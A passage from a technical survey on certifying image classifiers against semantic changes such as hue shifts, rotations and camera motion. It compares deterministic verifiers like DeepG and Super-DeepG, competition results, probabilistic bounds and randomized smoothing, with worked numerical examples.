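Semantify-NN, by Mohapatra and colleagues, uses the same trick to write whole colour changes as network layers. Hue suits this because the red, green and blue values are piecewise linear in it. As pure red turns towards yellow, green rises in a straight line from 0 to 255 over 60° of the colour wheel. Another colour value then starts to change, so there is a corner at every multiple of 60°. PRoA's range of ±90° takes every coloured pixel through about three of these corners, and each one loosens the linear bounds,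 as the bend in h₂ did.

Cutting the range into pieces helps here too, but takes a lot of computing. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) compares ways of choosing the pieces for brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. Each method ran for an hour and a half on one graphics card for most networks, and for three hours on eight cards for the larger ones, a ResNet-18 and an AlexNet.

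Uneven lighting needs more parameters. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a test with a bias field, a smooth pattern that brightens some parts of a picture more than others. The field has 16 parameters, which a first layer turns into a CIFAR-10 picture, so the verifier handles 16 inputs instead of 3,072.

### Rotation: DeepG's three steps

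A pixel's value changes nonlinearly with the angle of rotation. The source point moves along an arc, so its coordinates depend on the sine and cosine of the angle, and interpolation adds kinks. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, its left neighbour 40 and its right neighbour 120. The value falls by 60 per pixel of movement if the source point moves left, but rises by only 20 per pixel if it moves right.

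Semantify-NN and FGV, a fast method from 2022, put bounds on each operation in the formula separately, and the slack adds up. DeepG (2019) instead treats the pixel's value as a single function of the angle and encloses it between two straight lines. It finds the upper line as follows, and the lower one in the same way from below:

1. Calculate the pixel's value at some sampled angles, and find the line that is nowhere below these samples and has the smallest average gap to them.
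2. Find a Lipschitz constant L, which is a limit on how fast the difference between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
3. Cut the range into short pieces. At the midpoint of each, calculate how far the pixel's value is above the line, and add L times half the piece's width. Raise the line by the largest result.

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) proves that the rate of change is bounded with bilinear interpolation, so Step 2 is always possible.

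In the example, suppose each degree of rotation moves the source point a tenth of a pixel along the row. For a rotation of θ degrees between −1° and 1°, the pixel's value is then 100 + 6θ when θ is negative and 100 + 2θ when it is positive. Samples at −1°, −0.5°, 0.5° and 1° give 94, 97, 101 and 102, and the best line on or above them is 99 + 4θ. At θ = 0, the line is at 99 but the pixel's value is 100, so the line is not an upper bound between the samples.

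The difference between the two changes by 2 per degree, but suppose the program can only establish L = 3. With four pieces, the largest excess at a midpoint is 0.5, and the margin for the rest of the piece is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The program therefore raises the line by 1.25, to 100.25 + 4θ, which holds at every angle in the range. With 40 pieces it would raise the line by 1.025, close to the smallest sufficient increase of 1.

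### What Super-DeepG changes

DeepG is slow because it runs an optimisation program for every pixel in step 1 and keeps subdividing the worst piece in step 3. Super-DeepG, which came out in April 2026, replaces both steps with formulas that a graphics card can apply to all pixels at once (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, *Certified geometric robustness*, 2026).

For step 1, they prove that the best line always touches at least one of the samples. The program can therefore calculate the best slope through each sample directly and keep the best line overall. Ten samples turned out to be about as good as a thousand. For step 2, they reuse existing code. For step 3, they cut the range into N equal pieces from the start and process them in one pass. To be as precise as DeepG with an error setting ε, they need

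N ≥ L · (width of the range) / 2ε,

which is about 250 for one-degree intervals on handwritten digits. A smaller N gives looser lines, but they still hold everywhere. The lines then form a first layer, and CROWN bounds the rest of the network.

Both methods cut the parameter range into intervals and need a separate proof for each. The table gives results for small networks with four or five layers on the first 100 test pictures. "Certified" is the share of all 100 pictures for which every interval has a proof.

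| Data (accuracy on unchanged pictures) | Change | Interval size | Certified: DeepG | Certified: Super-DeepG | Seconds per picture: DeepG / Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (98%) | Rotation, ±30° | 1° | 98.0% | 98.0% | 210.72 / 0.40 |
| MNIST (98%) | Rotation, ±30° | 6° | 86.0% | 86.0% | 48.38 / 1.14 |
| MNIST (99%) | Shift, ±1 pixel both ways | 0.2 pixels | 98.0% | 98.0% | 460.93 / 1.34 |
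| CIFAR-10 (74%) | Rotation, ±10° | 1° | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2,389.70 / 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10 (79%) | Scaling, ±1% | 1% | 69.0% | 75.0% | 248.13 / 0.83 |

In the first row, every digit that the network classifies correctly when upright is certified for the whole 60° range. Super-DeepG is 526 times faster there, but it ran on a graphics card, while DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new formulas from that of the hardware, although the formulas make the graphics card usable.

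More detailed photographs are much harder to certify. On TinyImageNet, Cohen and colleagues tested a ResNet that classifies 59% of the unchanged pictures correctly. Super-DeepG certified 18% of the pictures for rotations within ±5°, in intervals of 0.02°, taking 3.73 seconds per picture. It certified 36% for scaling by up to 2%, and 48% for shearing (slanting the picture) by up to 2%. Cohen and colleagues stress that the network was not trained for geometric changes. However, it comes from a verification competition, and its training probably used linear bounds against pixel noise, which tends to make networks easier to verify.

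### Narrow intervals or better lines

In the first two rows of the table, using 60 intervals of 1° instead of ten intervals of 6° raised the certified share from 86% to 98%. Narrower intervals normally take longer. Super-DeepG's 6° run is slower in the table only because it used a thousand samples in step 1, compared with ten in the 1° run. With ten samples, the 6° run takes 0.13 seconds per picture and still certifies 86%.

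*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) takes the opposite approach and fits each pixel more closely, using several line segments instead of one. With 6° intervals, it certified 91% of the digits, five percentage points more than Super-DeepG, but took 28.3 seconds per picture. Super-DeepG with 1° intervals certified more digits in less time, though the times come from different computers.

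FGV relies almost entirely on narrow intervals. On a digit network that its developers trained for it, FGV certified 94.2% of pictures within ±30°, taking 0.002 seconds per picture. Super-DeepG certified about the same share but took 0.17 seconds per picture. On the CIFAR-10 network from the table, which had ordinary adversarial training, FGV certified at most 23%, even with ten million intervals of 0.000002° each. Super-DeepG certified 65% of the same pictures, so real failures can't explain FGV's lower share. Rounding is a likely cause, because an interval that narrow moves even a corner of the picture by less than a millionth of a pixel, which is about the limit of precision of the arithmetic that graphics cards normally use.

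Splitting takes much longer when several parameters vary at once. A rotation range of 60° makes 60 one-degree intervals. If the camera can also shift in two directions, and the assessor cuts each direction into 20 parts, there are 60 × 20 × 20 = 24,000 cells to prove. At Super-DeepG's speed for rotating digits, that would take 160 seconds per picture instead of 0.40. The real time would be longer, because each cell also takes longer than a rotation interval, about twice as long in the test with shifts in two directions. With three parameters and 250 pieces along each, step 3 has over 15 million midpoints per cell. Random sampling doesn't have this problem, since 180 draws without a failure support the same statement for three parameters as for one.

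The assessor can't avoid the product by proving rotations and shifts separately. A rotation may move a pixel's source point half a pixel right while a shift moves it half a pixel left, so the two cancel there but add up in another part of the picture. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, show that because of the kinks from interpolation, the separate effects don't determine the joint effect even for very small changes. When they used a model of the joint effect to choose harmful combinations for CIFAR-10 pictures, they found 51 changed labels, compared with 41 for a model that adds up the separate effects.

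### How large can the network be?

The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the 13 programs that took part this July. A program earned 10 points for a proof, or for a failure that the organisers could reproduce, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds, optimised slopes and splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main part of the competition. These are its results on some of the tests with pictures:

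| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign networks with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
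| Generators of road pictures, with a network that checks them | 0.5 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 is the largest network by far, but some of its 18 cases allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are tiny by current standards, yet more than a third of their cases stayed undecided, even with changes of at most one level out of 255. The road pictures come closest to functional perturbations, because five numbers determine each picture, one for the distance to the car ahead and four for the surroundings. With so few inputs, α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 cases, on networks of up to 68 million parameters. A test with camera motion produced 93 proofs in 100 cases, but only for movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

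None of these counts estimates how often a typical picture can be certified. The researchers who proposed several of the tests had removed the cases that were easy to prove. For the transformers, they had also removed the cases in which an attack found a failure.

One entry, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. This result needs checking because the test has almost no known failures, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. Among the other entries, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum gave 58, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

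A deterministic certificate has no δ, but it can still be false. The verifier may have a bug, or its calculations may leave out the rounding that occurs when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs in a form that a separate program can check.

### What an undecided case means

A verifier can return a proof, a reproducible failure, or neither if time runs out or its bounds are too loose. For example, the tiny network above had no failures, but interval bounds over the whole range gave a lead of −0.8, which was too loose to prove this. Super-DeepG doesn't search for failures, so the 41% of TinyImageNet pictures that the network got right but Super-DeepG could not certify may include robust ones.

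Counting undecided cases as failures can reverse a comparison between networks. Ladner and colleagues give figures for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one wider than the other, under additive noise of up to 2 levels. The verifier α,β-CROWN had a limit of 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test pictures.

| Network | Right without noise | Proved | Undecided | Proved or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
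| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The wider network is certainly harder to verify, with almost six percentage points fewer pictures proved robust. The share of pictures with an actual failure is about 11% for both networks, and if most of the undecided pictures are robust, the wider network is the better one.

The share of pictures proved robust can also depend on the random starting values used in training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in these values. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. α,β-CROWN proved robustness to additive noise of up to 0.007 for an average of 54.3% of 100 pictures, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the classifiers. A developer who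 retrains a network, even with the same data and settings, therefore has to verify it again.

A verifier can limit the failure probability even if it leaves some intervals undecided. Suppose it proves 57 of the 60 one-degree intervals for a picture and leaves three undecided. If all angles are equally likely, the failure probability is at most 3/60, or 5%, and this bound has no sampling error. The assessor can then split the three remaining degrees into smaller intervals or search them for a failure.

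## What do methods that combine sampling with certificates guarantee?

A verifier that proves 57 of 60 equally likely intervals bounds the failure probability without drawing a single sample. Other methods mix proofs, probabilities and samples in different ways. Researchers call nearly all the results certificates, although they mean different things:

| Method | What is random | What it guarantees | For which network |
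|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound | the perturbation | lower and upper limits on the failure probability | the original one |
| Linear bounds with a noise distribution | the perturbation | an upper limit on the failure probability | the original one |
| CC-Cert | the perturbation and the assessor's samples | an upper limit on the failure probability, if an assumption about the scores holds | the original one |
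| Randomized smoothing | the assessor's samples | no change in the range alters the label, at confidence 1 − δ | a majority vote |
| Changes described in words | nothing | the exact points where the label changes along a path of vectors | the original one |

### Closing in on the exact probability

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, turned the calculation with the 60 intervals into a general algorithm. It treats the possible inputs as a box with a known distribution:

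1. Start with the whole box, a lower limit of 0 on the failure probability and an upper limit of 1.
2. Take the most probable undecided boxes and bound the network's scores on each, as a verifier does.
3. If the network is provably wrong everywhere in a box, add the box's probability to the lower limit. If it is provably right everywhere, subtract the box's probability from the upper limit.
4. Split the boxes that remain undecided and return to step 2.

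Both limits hold whenever the program stops, so there is no δ. Suppose all brightness levels in a range are equally likely and the network fails on the darkest tenth. If the bounds settle every interval except the one containing the edge of the failing region, each split halves the undecided interval. After ten splits, the program has analysed 21 intervals and shown that the failure probability is between 9.96% and 10.06%. Plain sampling would need more than five million draws to get limits this close together at δ = 10⁻⁴.

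More parameters make this much slower because the undecided boxes then lie along a line or a surface. Narrowing the gap to one in a thousand takes roughly a thousand boxes with two parameters and a million with three. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also notes this exponential growth. The method is therefore unsuitable for noise on every pixel value, but it could work for brightness or hue if a first layer turns θ into a picture.

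The program has to calculate the probability of any box exactly. It can do this when the parameters are independent, when they follow a mixture of such distributions, and, with an extra linear layer, when they are correlated Gaussians. In tests by Boetius and colleagues on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program. They haven't yet accounted for rounding errors.

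### Linear bounds for random noise

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, dealt with noise on every pixel value and did no splitting. They start from a linear lower bound on the right label's lead over a wrong one:

lead ≥ m + a₁v₁ + … + a_n v_n,

where v is the noise and m is the bound's value for the unchanged picture. The bound holds as long as no v_i is larger than ε in size. A worst-case proof needs m > ε(|a₁| + … + |a_n|), since every v_i could have the most harmful sign. If the v_i are independent and symmetric around zero, they mostly cancel out, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

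probability that the wrong label wins ≤ exp( −m² / 2ε²(a₁² + … + a_n²) ).

When there are several wrong labels, an assessor adds up the bounds for all of them. The calculation uses no samples, so the paper's "99.99% confidence" is a probability over the noise.

Suppose all 3,072 coefficients for a CIFAR-10 picture have the same size a. The worst-case proof then needs m > 3,072aε, while m = 238aε is enough for a failure probability of 0.01%. With the same linear bound, the noise could be 13 times as strong. The real gains were much smaller. The table gives the largest ε that Weng and colleagues could certify, averaged over ten pictures:

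| Network | Worst case | Failure probability up to 0.01% | Failure probability up to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05818 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 neurons | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 |

In the last row, accepting a failure probability of 95% instead of 0.01% gains almost nothing. The obstacle must therefore be the linear bound, which has to hold for every noise pattern up to ε, including patterns that practically never occur, and gets looser as ε grows.

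Gaussian noise causes a further problem because it has no upper limit. Weng and colleagues rely on the rule that a Gaussian value stays within three standard deviations 99.7% of the time, but that rule applies to a single pixel value. If the noise is independent across pixels, all 784 values of an MNIST digit stay within three standard deviations in only 12% of draws, and in the other 88% the linear bound may not hold. A limit of six standard deviations would fix this, because at least one value exceeds it in only about 1.5 draws per million. The assessor can add that probability to the failure probability, although the wider limit also loosens the linear bound.

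*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) combines linear bounds with splitting on neurons instead of inputs. A ReLU is linear in each of its two branches, so the linear bounds become exact after finitely many splits. Wang and Tsiotras gave each program two minutes per case to decide whether the failure probability was at most 5%. For a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with three hidden layers, the better version of *BaB-prob* decided 90% of the cases, compared with 33% for PROVEN and 3% for the program of Boetius and colleagues. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, Boetius and colleagues' program decided 92%, compared with 48% for *BaB-prob*.

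The method still has sampling error because Wang and Tsiotras estimated the branch probabilities from samples. Each is the probability that Gaussian noise satisfies many linear inequalities at once, which is slow to calculate exactly. Their decisions have a confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases. But at a 5% tolerance, 180 runs of the network without a failure support the same conclusion at that confidence, whatever the network's size. At that tolerance, their method is therefore worth the extra computation only if it calculates the branch probabilities exactly.

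### CC-Cert and rare failures

CC-Cert works for any network and handles functional perturbations. Its margin test, which Zhang and colleagues later adopted in PRoA, compares Z, the largest change in any score, with d, half the original gap. PRoA counts how often Z reaches d, while CC-Cert also uses the size of Z.

For any t > 0, the quantity e^(t(Z − d)) is at least 1 when Z ≥ d and positive otherwise. Its average is therefore at least the probability that Z ≥ d. For a picture that the network originally classifies correctly, this gives the Chernoff–Cramér bound:

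p(x) ≤ P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td).

The bound holds for every t, so the assessor can choose the t that makes it smallest. Suppose d = 0.4 and nearly all rotations change the scores by 0.1, but one in 100,000 changes them by 0.6 and produces a wrong label. The smallest bound is then about 0.2%, at t ≈ 24. This is valid but far above the true failure probability of 0.001%.

The average E[e^(tZ)] is unknown, so Pautov and colleagues estimate it from 30 batches of 200 random perturbations. For each batch, their program tries 500 values of t up to 10,000 and keeps the smallest bound. It then takes the largest of the 30 bounds and divides it by 0.9.

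In the example, there is a 94% chance that all 6,000 draws miss the harmful rotations. In that case, every sampled Z is 0.1, and t = 100 gives e⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. CC-Cert would then report a failure probability below 10⁻¹², although the true value is 10⁻⁵.

Pautov and colleagues do prove a guarantee, but it depends on C, the standard deviation of e^(tZ) divided by its mean. With n draws per batch, the chance that a batch average falls below 90% of the true average is at most

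1 / (1 + 0.01n/C²).

They assume that C is about 1. With n = 200, the chance is then at most 1/3 for one batch and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for all 30. But in the example, C is about 316 at t = 100, and the upper bound for all 30 batches is 99.94%, so there is practically no guarantee. This can't be detected from the samples, because a sample that contains none of the harmful rotations also makes C look small. The proof also treats t as fixed, while the program picks the most favourable t for each batch.

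The results are still useful as counts of draws that passed the margin test. A single draw with Z ≥ d raises its batch's bound, and therefore the value CC-Cert reports, to at least 1/200 (0.5%). Every approval at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ or less therefore means that all 6,000 draws passed. By the exact binomial rule, this supports a failure probability below about 0.15% at δ = 10⁻⁴.

For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, CC-Cert approved 71.0% of the pictures at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 64.6% at 10⁻¹⁰ for a network with ordinary training. The network classified 73.4% correctly at all 20 angles of a test grid. For scaling combined with brightness, CC-Cert approved 10.4% at 10⁻¹⁰, but only 10.2% passed the grid test, so at least one approved picture fails on the grid. A coarse grid would be very unlikely to hit a region that random draws hit less than once in ten billion tries, unless the region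 lies at the very edge of the range.

Pautov and colleagues argue that their method needs fewer samples than the Clopper–Pearson bound because it uses the distribution of Z. But this reduction depends on the assumption about changes the sample may have missed. In January 2026, *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* still described the sampled bound as a "high-confidence probabilistic robustness guarantee".

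### Randomized smoothing for brightness and blur

In randomized smoothing, the engineer chooses the smoothing distribution from which the program draws random changes to the picture for the vote. In TSS, Li and colleagues extended this idea from pixel noise to functional perturbations.

Take a brightness shift b, and let the smoothing add a further random shift from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the original network labels a share q of the randomly shifted pictures "truck". If the scene becomes brighter by b, the random shifts centre on b instead of 0. The most fragile network with the share q returns "truck" for every total shift below σ · Φ⁻¹(q) and another label above it. Its share of "truck" labels drops to

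Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) − b/σ ),

which is more than half as long as b < σ · Φ⁻¹(q). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of hypothesis tests, no other network with the same q loses more votes. The argument for darker scenes is the same.

For ImageNet, Li and colleagues use σ = 0.4, where full brightness is 1, with 100,000 draws and δ = 0.1%. If the network labels 85,000 of the draws "truck", the true share is at least 84.65% with 99.9% confidence. Since σΦ⁻¹(0.8465) ≈ 0.409, the vote stays "truck" for every shift up to 0.409 in either direction.

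The guarantee covers the worst shift in the range and needs no assumption about how often each shift occurs. It is probabilistic only because q is estimated. But it doesn't cover the original network, which is wrong on 15% of the random shifts in this example and so would fail a 5% tolerance under the smoothing distribution. Zhao similarly notes that smoothing certifies a safe range of perturbations, not a failure probability.

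A car or aircraft would have to use the vote, which means running the network many times for each picture. The certificate also applies to an ideal vote with infinitely many draws. At a shift of 0.3, it guarantees "truck" only 61% of that vote, so a vote with 100 draws could still give the wrong answer about 2% of the time.

The derivation requires that two shifts in a row have the same effect as a single shift, and clipping breaks this rule. Li and colleagues leave clipping out, so their certificates don't cover a picture whose bright areas have turned completely white.

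The strengths of successive blurs also add up if strength is measured as the squared radius, but strength can't be negative. Li and colleagues found that drawing it from an exponential distribution works best. With a mean of 10, the same kind of argument certifies squared radii up to 10 · ln(1/(2(1 − q))). To certify a squared radius of 36, the original network has to be right on 98.6% of the random blurs (q = 0.986).

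### Rotation and interpolation error

Because of interpolation, two rotations don't add up exactly to one, so a vote over random rotations has no such certificate. Fischer, Baader and Vechev worked on this problem in 2020. According to Li and colleagues, their method certified 16% of ImageNet pictures, but only against rotations drawn from a fixed distribution, not against every angle. TSS covers every angle by smoothing with pixel noise instead:

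1. Rotate the picture to many evenly spaced angles.
2. At each angle, add Gaussian noise to the pixel values many times and estimate the share q of the right label. The vote then stays the same for every picture within a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(q).
3. Calculate an upper limit on the interpolation error, which is the distance from the picture at any angle in the range to the nearest of the rotated pictures from step 1.
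4. Certify the whole range if this limit is below the smallest distance from step 2.

In step 3, the program compares pictures at many angles, spaced more closely than those in step 1, and adds a margin based on how fast pixel values can change between these angles. This takes no extra runs of the network. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 angles in step 1 and 200 more between each neighbouring pair in step 3.

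Testing hundreds of angles doesn't multiply the chance of a false certificate. If the vote is too weak at one angle, the method can issue a certificate only if the test at that angle is wrong. So if each test has at most a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of a false certificate is also at most 0.1%.

The safe distance is small. With σ = 0.5 and q = 90%, it is 0.64, which for an ImageNet picture amounts to an average change of about 0.4 of a level per pixel value. The noise also makes pictures harder to recognise, and the program blacks out everything outside a central circle, which is 21% of a square picture. The table gives the results for ImageNet, where an ordinary network has an accuracy of 74.4%:

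| Change | Accuracy of the vote on unchanged pictures | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% |

For brightness, smoothing lowers accuracy only slightly and the gain is large, since attacks within the same range reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 18.4%. For rotation, smoothing removes more than a third of the accuracy even on unrotated pictures. Halving the noise to σ = 0.25 raises accuracy to 55.6% but reduces the certified share to 9.8%. Doubling it to σ = 1 lowers accuracy to 32.2% and the certified share to 20.0%.

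When TSS came out, smoothing could certify far more pictures than deterministic methods could. On CIFAR-10, TSS certified 63.6% of pictures for rotations of up to 30°, compared with 10.6% for DeepG. Deterministic methods have since become much faster. For rotations of up to 10°, Super-DeepG certified 65.0% of pictures in under 8 seconds each, without a vote or a δ. TSS certified 70.6% on a different network, usually in under 200 seconds per picture. Smoothing still has the advantage for large photographs because it treats the network as a black box, although TSS takes 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet picture.

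### Changes described in words

Unlike a change in brightness, a change to dusk or to an unusual viewpoint has no simple formula. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) describes such changes with text. A vision-language model such as CLIP turns pictures and sentences into vectors of length one. It classifies a picture by picking the label whose text vector has the largest inner product with the picture's vector.

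The user writes two prompts, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their vectors span a plane. The method turns the part of the picture's vector that lies in this plane by an angle φ and leaves the rest alone. The lead of one label over another is then

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

with constants that follow from the vectors. Setting this to zero gives the exact angles at which the label can change. In one example, the label stays "gyoza" over the first 77% of the range and then becomes "samosa".

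Suppose A = 0.03, B = −0.04 and C = 0.01. The lead starts at 0.04 and falls to zero at φ = 48.4°. If φ is equally likely to take any value from 0° to 60°, the label has an 81% chance of staying the same, and this figure has no sampling error.

The certificate is exact only for the path of vectors, and real photographs may not lie on that path. Yang and colleagues allow for a mismatch of up to δ, which here is a distance between vectors, not an error probability. The lead must then exceed δ times the distance between the two labels' text vectors. With δ = 0.02 and a distance of 0.5, the certified range in the example shrinks from 48.4° to 36.9°. At δ = 1, the method can't certify anything, because the lead never exceeds the distance between the text vectors. The vectors of a picture and a matching text are already a distance of 1 apart if their inner product is 0.5. Yang and colleagues tried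 several values of δ but did not measure how large the mismatch is in practice.

They compared their paths with real sequences of images that show the intended change, by calculating the share of each on which the label stays the same. On photographs of cars from different viewpoints, the two shares differed by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 31.7 for a method that blends two pictures. For aircraft the difference was still 26.8 points, compared with 31.9 for blending. For changes in illumination, it was 6.8 points on pictures of food and 7.3 on scenes of human activities, only slightly better than blending, at 7.4 and 7.9. The vision-language model put the real photographs in order, so the test isn't independent of it. The method also measures a change in light as an angle between vectors, and an assessor would need photographs taken at known light levels to convert that angle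 into stops.

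## How do estimates and certificates compare for cameras on cars and aircraft?

Rotating a picture on a screen only roughly imitates a moving camera. When a camera turns right, perspective squeezes one side of the picture and stretches the other. When it moves forward, near objects grow faster in the picture than distant ones.

### A camera movement as a formula

For flat scenes such as road markings, traffic signs and runways, the effect of a movement has an exact formula. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use it to extend deterministic certificates to camera motion. A homography is a map that sends straight lines to straight lines, and it turns one picture of a flat surface into the picture from another camera position:

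H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹

K contains the focal length and the centre of the picture, R is the camera's rotation and t is its movement. The vector n is perpendicular to the surface, and d is the distance to the surface. Because the formula divides the movement by the distance, a 10 cm movement has a hundred times more effect when the surface is 1 m away than when it is 100 m away. If the camera only turns, t is zero and n and d drop out of the formula, so it also holds for scenes with depth.

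Take a camera with a focal length of f pixels that turns to the right by an angle ψ. A pixel a to the right of the centre and b below it gets its value from the point (a₀, b₀) of the old picture:

a₀ = f (f sin ψ + a cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ)

b₀ = f b / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ)

With f = 500 and a turn of 5°, the pixel at (100, 50) shows what was at (146.3, 51.1), while the pixel at (−100, 50) shows what was at (−55.3, 49.3). The right half of the new picture therefore squeezes the scene slightly, and the left half stretches it.

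Some camera movements change the picture in simple ways. Rolling the camera about its viewing direction rotates the picture. For a level camera above flat ground, moving sideways slants the picture and moving up or down rescales it vertically, but moving forward does not simply zoom in.

Durand and colleagues enclose each pixel value between straight lines, as DeepG does. This requires a limit on how fast the value can change. No such limit exists if the denominator in the formula reaches zero, because the source point then goes to infinity, but in these tests that happens only at turns of 72° or more. For smaller turns, they prove that the source point moves fastest at one of a few known angles, such as the ends of the range, which makes the limit easy to calculate. They use up to two line segments for each bound and pass the result to VENUS, a verifier that can search the enclosed set of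 pictures exhaustively.

### What the verifier could prove

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the VNN-COMP verification competition on 100 pictures per data set. The table gives the share of pictures with a proof.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Tilt up or down, 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Turn sideways, 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
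| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

They take the zeros as further evidence that the traffic-sign networks lack robustness. But 178 of the 600 traffic-sign cases ran out of time, so up to 30% could still be robust. Even a failure that VENUS finds isn't always real, because the enclosed set includes pictures that no camera position produces.

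The share of digits with a proof falls as the range of sideways turns widens, from 76% for turns of up to 1° to 57% for 3°, 25% for 5° and zero for 10°. Durand and colleagues mention that cutting the range into small intervals usually helps, as it did when Super-DeepG certified ordinary rotations. Until someone repeats the camera tests with smaller intervals, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from failures and how much from loose bounds. Super-DeepG's fast formulas should work for homographies too, since they need only the pixel values and a limit on how fast those values change.

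The difficulty also depends partly on how the software fills the edges that a turn leaves empty. For sideways turns of up to 2.5°, the verifier certified 34% of CIFAR-10 pictures with black edges and 42% with mirrored edges. The angles don't correspond to those of a real camera, because the researchers chose focal lengths so that the same angle would have a similar effect on each data set.

Their last test, which is closer to aviation, uses a network that detects whether the runway is visible to help the pilot decide whether to continue the approach. The verifier certified 16% of the test pictures for movements of 10 cm and only 1% for rotations of 1°.

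These two changes are very different in size. If an aircraft is 100 m above a runway and climbs by 10 cm, a point on the ground 100 pixels below the centre of the picture moves by about 0.1 pixels. A turn of 1° with a focal length of 500 pixels moves the centre by 8.7 pixels. If the heights in the test were similar, failing to certify 84% of pictures for a movement of 10 cm suggests that either the network is very fragile or the bounds are very loose, but we can't tell which from the percentages.

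Still, 10 cm is much more than the hundredth of a millimetre used in the camera-motion cases of this year's verification competition. Cohen and colleagues developed Super-DeepG with runway detection in mind, but tested it only on digits and ordinary photographs. They have yet to extend it from classifying images to locating objects in them.

### Voting over camera positions

Hu, Liu and colleagues use randomized smoothing for camera motion. Durand and colleagues point out that this requires a point cloud, a three-dimensional model of the scene made of measured points. With a point cloud, the scene doesn't have to be flat.

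Camera-motion smoothing takes the majority vote of the network's predictions on views from random camera positions. Moving a camera by 2 cm and then by 3 cm along a line is the same as moving it by 5 cm, so the certificate for brightness shifts also applies here. If the positions vary with a standard deviation of 5 cm and the original network is right on 90% of them, the majority label stays the same for movements of up to 1.28 × 5 = 6.4 cm. Pixel-wise smoothing, a later variant, adds random noise to the pixel values instead. It has to bound how much the picture changes between neighbouring camera positions, much as TSS does for rotation.

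As with other kinds of smoothing, the vehicle has to use the vote, which takes 3,000 network runs a second at 100 draws per picture and 30 pictures a second. Both certificates also assume that the point cloud is accurate, so they don't cover a van that parked there after someone measured the scene.

### A label for every pixel

A car must also detect where the road ends. In semantic segmentation, a network gives each pixel a label, such as "road" or "pedestrian", so a picture of 720 by 960 pixels has 691,200 labels. Suppose an assessor tries to show that all of them stay the same in 99.9% of draws by adding up each label's probability of changing. The average label would then have to change in fewer than 1.5 draws per billion.

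Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, avoid this sum by turning each perturbed picture into a single number. They use conformal inference, which ranks past errors to find a limit that a new draw from the same distribution will rarely exceed. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a first batch of perturbed pictures and work out a typical range for every score of every pixel.
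2. Draw 8,000 more pictures. For each, find the score that strays furthest relative to its typical range, and record how far it strays.
3. Take the second-largest of these 8,000 numbers and widen all ranges by that factor.
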